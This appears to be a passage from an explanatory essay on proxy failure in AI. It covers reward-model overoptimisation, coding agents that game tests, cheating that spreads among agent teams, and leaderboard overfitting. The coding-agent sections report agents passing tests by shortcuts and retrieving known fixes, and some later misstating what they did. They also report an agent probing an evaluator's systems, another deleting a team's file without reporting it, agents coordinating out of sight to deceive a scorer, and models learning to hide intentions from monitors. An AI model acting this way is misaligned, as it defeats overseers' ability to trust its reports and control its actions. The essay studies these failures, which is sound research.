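Choosing among 60,000 answers is worse here than choosing among ten, although the proxy score rises with every row of the table. The peak is fairly flat, so choosing among 1,000 answers instead of 147 makes the result only slightly worse.

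For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, and the whole gain is lost by d = 7.39. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has better support, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

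These curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are less regular. One question in the experiment was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are also an imperfect measure of how good an answer is. This does not affect the measured curves, in which the gold score is the goal by definition, but it limits what can be inferred from them about human readers.

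### What moves the peak

As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n example, halving β would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

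A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues, who tested only these two sizes, had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it acted much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

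Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. They link α to the regressional effect. Since ordinary noise would not make the gold score fall, they attribute β mainly to the extremal effect, as optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy has learned to score. They did not expect to see deliberate manipulation, because their models were too weak for it, and they advise against extrapolating to stronger models.

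### What later work confirmed or changed

Other researchers have reproduced the basic pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) did so with openly available models, although with best-of-n sampling the fall was hard to see until the researchers added noise to 25% of the labels. Combining several reward models reduced the problem. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

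Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score achievable by optimising against a proxy grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues also derive the relationship from a simplified model, in which ten times as much data supports only one or two further units of KL. A developer who buys more human judgements can therefore optimise only slightly harder. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested these findings with human judges or by training a language model.

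Many reward models are now language models that read two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train story-writing models. Larger judges again helped, even when they were larger than the model they trained. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced worse writers, as measured by the gold model. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is thus a poor guide to how well a proxy works once a model is optimised against it. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results.

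One result differs from that of the 2022 experiment. Under the reasoning judges, the largest writing model reached its best gold score after about 130 training steps and a middle-sized one after about 320, while the smallest were still near their best when training ended around step 460. This suggests that stronger models may exploit a proxy sooner. But Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other.

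The story experiment also shows that a gold score can miss important flaws. In one of the settings where the gold model favoured the verdict-only judges, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. When a different judge compared the two kinds of output, the stories that the gold model favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### Goblins

Proxy effects also appear in consumer products. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen goblins mentioned in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their check. They found that its use had risen by 175%, an increase that no quality test had flagged.

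OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. OpenAI wanted this personality to be playful, and the proxy was a reward signal that scored answers for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

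OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. Some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, also became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

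### The five-part test

CoastRunners meets all five conditions. The reward was the score, which is separate from progress in the race, and the score rose above the human level while the boat went round in circles. OpenAI could see the boat's position directly, so it did not have to estimate progress. Bad steering does not explain the failure to race, because the agent timed its turns to the reappearance of three targets, and the loop earned more than a normal finish could.

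The evidence for the hand is weaker because OpenAI published no approval scores for it. But the fix supports the explanation, since the team dealt with the problem by changing only what the evaluators could see.

The goblin case does not meet the fourth condition. OpenAI has good evidence that the reward caused the habit, but counting goblins does not measure how helpful or playful the answers were. Some users were annoyed, while OpenAI says that a single goblin could be charming. The case shows that a reward can have unintended effects, but it does not show that the answers became worse overall.

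The gold-model experiment passes most convincingly. The researchers had an independent measure at every step and set the optimisation pressure themselves, so they could compare the same questions at n = 10 and n = 60,000. The gold score fell even under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among its answers, so damage to the model's writing from reinforcement learning, whatever the reward, cannot fully explain the result. The fall also came later with larger proxies, as expected if errors in the proxy caused it.

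## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that works through programming tasks with little human help. It can read and edit files, run programs and often search the web. Agents now write more code than people can read, so developers judge much of it by automatic tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. The goal is working code, and the proxy is the share of tests it passes. A tax calculator that is right only for the three incomes in the test file passes every test but is useless to the person who asked for it.

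### How training on tests rewards bad code

In reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that passed the tests. Nobody reads the code, so if the problem is to calculate a tax, a program that calculates it earns the same reward as one that only stores the expected answers.

Suppose that on a hard problem the model finds a real solution in 5% of attempts and passes by a shortcut in 10%. Two thirds of the reward goes to the shortcut. If it solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and takes a shortcut in 1%, the shortcut gets about 1% of the reward. These figures are invented, but they suggest that models learn to cheat mainly on hard problems. Models may also cheat more when a task is hard. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found that some cheated on harder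 versions of tasks after behaving well on the standard ones, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked directly for the effect of training by comparing four pairs of openly available models in up to eight settings. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning. In two coding settings, one test expects a wrong answer, so code that passes every test must be wrong. In another setting, the model has to summarise articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the format of the answers, so a model that invents a summary passes.

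In all four pairs, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in training. Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill, because a few of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

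### Telling the agent not to cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. The models did not seem confused about what users wanted, and they disavowed such strategies when METR asked them.

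METR also varied the instructions on one task. With the original wording, the model cheated in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. It was 70% both when METR asked it not to "reward hack" and when METR told it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. All these figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small number of runs. With 20 runs per wording, 80% and 95% would differ by only three runs, so the last instruction may not have increased cheating. But none of the instructions came close to stopping it.

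Firmer instructions do more to reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches for published solutions towards probing the test infrastructure.

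Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid. This nearly eliminated cheating in a setting where the model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale, but it helped much less with code. They point out that in ordinary use, people can't warn a model about an exploit nobody has thought of. Letting the model skip an impossible task reduced invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented them 7% of the time.

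### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks for coding agents often consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. An agent with web access can find the fix instead of working it out. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Cursor had a second AI review 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which runs had passed. The second AI classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved a known fix.

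Cursor then removed the projects' history and blocked most internet access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If retrieval accounted for 63% of the successes, it accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. The agent could apparently have fixed around three quarters of those bugs without looking anything up. How often an agent cheats therefore doesn't show how much cheating inflates its score.

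Cursor ran more models under both conditions on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The name in brackets is the setting for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Standard score (%) | Restricted score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.33 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
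| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points. The restricted score, measured when the agent cannot look up fixes, rose by 6.0 points, about 60% less than the apparent progress.

Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the results easier to believe. Retrieving a published fix counts as gaming only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can work out a fix itself. A programmer who finds and applies a published fix serves the user well, and Jain accepts that other evaluations might reasonably allow retrieval.

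*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers exercises with clearer rules. The agent hacks into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and the rules state which systems it may attack. An AI monitor read each run and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models attempted to cheat (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

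In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the agent wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. When asked about their behaviour afterwards, models did not consistently admit to attempts at cheating, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

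### Do more capable models game more?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that they game less. Agents received 30 tasks, from a small program for reading data files (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). Each task has two sets of tests. The visible ones check features separately, while the hidden ones combine the same features as a user would. For a database, visible tests check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group results, and a hidden test runs a query that needs both. The measure is

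gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, exceeded only by the worst tenth of runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents keep revising their code did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

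Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that builds every feature honestly but cannot make them work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. That is proxy failure, because the test score overstates the quality of the code, but the agent may not have gamed anything. Weaker models may well fail in this way more often. Hidden tests may also be poor at detecting deliberate cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge spotted clear cases very well and that hidden tests added little.

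Other studies found the opposite, that more capable models cheat more, or found no trend. In Jain's data, newer Claude models gained more from retrieval than older ones, but newer GPT models did not. Rogero notes that more capable models also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests, though Claude models were an exception. METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating.

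These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Finding a fix on the web takes skill, so better agents do it more often when they can. Building a large program whose parts work together also takes skill, so better agents have smaller gaps in SpecBench. Greater ability makes cheating both easier and less necessary, and which effect is larger depends on the task. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training also matter a great deal, which would explain why the exceptions are whole families of models from one developer.

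The evidence on whether more reasoning increases gaming is similarly mixed. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

### What a low cheating rate means

By December 2026, the leading models cheated much less in published tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and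 finished without reporting it.

Small differences in these rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, and shows that heavy reinforcement learning does not have to produce an agent that cheats all the time. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

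A measured cheating rate is itself a proxy, because it depends on both how often an agent cheats and how often the evaluator notices. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of those cases, for a measured rate of 8%. The developer then trains the agent to lower this rate, and it falls to 1.6%. The agent may now cheat in 2% of runs and still get caught 80% of the time, or it may still cheat in 10% of runs but get caught only 16% of the time. According to Rogero, the second outcome is a real risk when developers reward a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning, since the model can learn to hide its intentions while still cheating.

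An agent may also recognise a test and behave better in it than elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation, but a model can suspect this without writing it down. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing this awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

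*Reward-seeking* would make this problem worse. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts the grader will reward, even when that conflicts with what the user or developer wants. If the grader punishes cheating, such a model will look honest until it meets a grader it predicts it can fool. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested for this in 2026 by training OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grader prefer, then checking which preferences it followed when the grader's conflicted with the others. According to Rogero's summary of the study, o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and increasingly so as its original training progressed. This evidence concerns one older model and does not show that the December scores come from reward-seeking, but a low score alone could not rule that out.

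Users need to know much more than how often an agent cheats, even if the true rate is zero. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) tested the September version of Astra on real programming tasks and found no cheating in the 16 suspicious results checked. Astra's code passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks but the security tests on only 34.1%. Someone who relied on the functional tests alone would have accepted a lot of insecure code, even without any cheating.

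### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model in coding environments that it could exploit, after teaching it how such exploits work. Rogero reports that once the model had learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. In a comparison run that penalised cheating in the same environments, the other misbehaviour did not increase. Later training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats would have missed it.

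The same work supports a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that then exploits a test is following its instructions, so the reward does not teach it to break rules in general, just as opening a book in an open-book exam does not teach a student to be dishonest. Developers can also still see which tests are easy to exploit, though the method does not improve those tests. Researchers do not fully understand why it works, and later research found gaps in the protection. Anthropic recommends combining it with other safeguards.

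### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They were looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

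An incident like that cannot show whether agents picked up cheating from one another or each found it alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, where correct code always fails one faulty test. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The main results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most experiments, were as follows.

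| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| An empty record without that sentence | 6% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

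The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, because it shows that the system tolerates cheating. The sentence about acceptance supports this, since it produced cheating before there was anything to copy, and so does the effect of changing only the label on an identical cheat. The record may also supply a method, because honest code always fails and a teammate's code shows one way to pass. This fits the copying of rejected cheats. Both explanations are probably right, which would explain why rejecting a cheat helps but leaving its code visible still does harm.

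Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem were also more likely to cheat on the next. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, starting with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record on the first problem had also started empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

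Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the rise may have come from seeing honest teammates fail, because in a separate experiment, seeing six of them fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

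Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade working around it, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and relaying warnings before it is accepted.

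About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for Claude models generally, since Vaid cites a study in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only problems with a faulty test. Real projects presumably contain fewer tests that honest code cannot pass, so these rates are weak evidence of how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

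### Applying the five-part test

Passing tests is clearly different from writing working code, except where a benchmark doesn't specify whether agents may look up answers. Developers reward models for passing tests, and scores have risen, so this case meets the first three conditions.

For coding agents, proxy failure mostly means that the score overstates how well the agent does the task. The evidence that optimisation makes results on the actual goal worse is weaker here than in the gold-model experiment, where those results fell. Cursor's restricted score still rose between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the newer model was better at fixing bugs, though by less than the standard score implied. The hidden tests in SpecBench show a gap between proxy and goal, but they don't show that results on the goal got worse under optimisation pressure.

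Lack of skill may explain much of the SpecBench gap, but it cannot explain why agents pass a test that correct code must fail. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. METR's models knew what users wanted, but AISI acknowledges that some of its models may have thought their actions were permitted. The best evidence that the reward causes gaming comes from comparing four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, although greater skill may account for part of the increase.

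The spread of cheating between agents does not meet the second condition. Vaid's agents did not learn from reward during the experiments, and the most they could gain was the word "accepted" in a file. Training may have made them sensitive to that word, but the large differences between groups came from what the agents had seen others do. Imitation explains these differences better than optimisation pressure does. Students could similarly pick up careless methods from a supervisor in a laboratory that pays no bonuses.

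## Machine-learning leaderboards

Machine-learning researchers also compete on tests. An organiser splits a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, into a training set and a test set. Researchers train their methods on the training set, which everyone can use, and a public leaderboard ranks the methods by their results on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what such scores can justify, the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best previous score. Leaderboards are therefore a form of research evaluation, and they help decide which papers, methods and companies get attention and money. The goal is a method that works on new examples, and the proxy that researchers optimise is accuracy on the test set.

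### What happens when people reuse a test set

A method whose true accuracy is 50% will usually score between 49% and 51% on a test of 10,000 items. If many people submit such methods, somebody will be lucky. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give two rates for how the largest error grows with the number of submissions k and the number of test items n. If nobody adapts a submission to earlier scores, it grows roughly as √(log k / n). If people do adapt, it can grow as fast as √(k/n). With n = 10,000 and k = 100:

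- without adaptation: √(log 100 / 10,000) ≈ 0.02
- with adaptation, at worst: √(100 / 10,000) = 0.10

These are 2 and 10 percentage points. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they are a better guide to how fast the error grows than to its exact size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that achieves the faster growth. Suppose the hidden labels are 10,000 yes-or-no answers.

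1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list scores only about 0.4 points above chance on average, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. The expected scores for this example are as follows.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list (%) | Majority vote (%) | True accuracy (%) |
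|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 71.4 | 50 |

Making ten times as many submissions adds only 0.3 points to the best single list but roughly triples the gain from the vote. Few researchers would do this on purpose, but someone who tries a hundred settings, keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them is doing something similar. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects the problem to p-hacking in the empirical sciences, where researchers choose an analysis after seeing the data.

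Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, limits what participants can learn from their scores. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of one point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however often they submit. The attacker would no longer learn which lists scored slightly above 50%.

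The Ladder's guaranteed error grows as (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Leaving out constants again, this is about 0.11 for 100 submissions to a 10,000-item test, which is no better than √(k/n). For 10,000 submissions it is still only 0.12, while √(k/n) has reached 1, so the guarantee is most useful when there are many submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, the ranking barely changed, so the protection had little downside. The protection is weaker against participants who open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

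### Test sets that held up

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether the scores still reflected how well the classifiers handled new images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from a similar period on the image site Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

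Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet results closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point that models gained on the old ImageNet test images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If later models had owed their scores to tuning on the old images, they would have gained less than one point on the new images for each point on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder.

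*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to a regressional effect in the new test set. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but estimated this share from only about ten workers per image. Flickr's unfiltered photographs fit their labels less well on average than ImageNet's, so when a Flickr image scored well with ten workers, its score was probably too high. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the workers accepted the label 80.7% of the time for the new images and 85.2% for the old. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Some of that remainder could still come from reuse of the old test set, because tuning that inflated every model's old score equally would not change the slope relating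 new scores to old ones.

Kaggle normally splits each contest's test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winners. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 contests and found little overfitting. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the gap was at most about one percentage point, even among the top tenth of submissions. Large gaps in other contests came mainly from tiny test sets, one with 90 public items, or from splits that were not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

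Kaggle's rules may explain part of this good result. Contestants win on the private score, so they gain little by inflating the public one. Researchers who publish ImageNet results are not judged on a hidden second score, so the ImageNet result is more surprising than Kaggle's.

Several things may have protected these proxies. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, which Mania and colleagues calculate is enough to score over 250,000 models to within one point if nobody adapts to the results. The models also resemble one another. Among the 66 models they compared, a pair was on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a hundred similar models therefore gives far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a lucky score. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who only check whether a new method clearly beats the previous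 best are in effect following the Ladder. Unlike the attacker with random lists, researchers also have to train a working model on a fixed training set, which limits what they can submit.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks language models by visitors' votes rather than by performance on a fixed test set. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

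*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4 and Google had 10, while no academic laboratory had any. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

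In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Chatbot Arena to see how much luck could affect scores. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

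LMArena's operators dispute much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company may test versions privately, that they published this policy in March 2024, and that the two copies' scores agree within their margins of error. They estimate the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expect it to disappear as new votes arrive. Their note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the simulation does not separate picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and that helping companies pick better models is part of a benchmark's purpose.

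The operators are right about that distinction, but luck can matter more than their figure suggests when votes are few. The two copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes corrected it. LMArena has promised that if a company tested more than ten models at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

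Access to Arena's questions may matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. They trained the same small model on three mixtures of data and tested each version on ArenaHard and MMLU. For ArenaHard, an AI judge compared each version's answers to 500 Arena questions with those of a Meta model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

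| Arena data in training (%) | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

LMArena objects that an AI judge is not the same as human voters. The experiment still shows that training on Arena's questions can greatly improve results on similar questions without improving exam results.

The Llama 4 case is less disputed. Meta entered a version customised for human preferences that differed from the one it released to the public, so anyone who chose the public model because of that score was relying on a test of a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they changed their rules.

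### Tests that leak their answers

NIST, the American standards agency, reported in late 2025 that the evaluation company Scale AI had found models searching the web for benchmark answers, as coding agents do when they look up published bug fixes. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. NIST points out that such loopholes make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalise models that do the task as intended.

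Cursor's 2026 audit of coding agents suggests that leaks can change rankings as well as scores. When the agents could access published fixes, Opus 4.6 came last of five models and Composer 2.5 came third. Once Cursor restricted access, they swapped places, although fewer than five points separated the bottom three. On ImageNet, all the models faced the same harder images and their scores fell by similar amounts. A leak helps some models much more than others, so the ranking is less likely to stay the same.

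### Should a young field adopt a score?

ImageNet gave computer vision researchers a shared measure of progress, and some AI safety researchers want one too. Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for hidden goals or other worrying behaviour. Sam Marks, an alignment auditing researcher at Anthropic, argues that people in the field struggle to say what they are trying to do or whether it is working. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks proposes scoring new auditing tools by how much they help an AI agent find problems that researchers have planted in test models. Marks expects this to help newcomers choose projects and to make the field less dependent on the opinions of a few leading figures.

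Richard Ngo, replying on the same forum, calls "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argues that great advances introduce concepts that people cannot score against the old ones, so a metric chosen beforehand would steer researchers away from them. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would have had no idea which number to improve. Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, and that junior researchers in a confusing field ought to be unsure what to work on.

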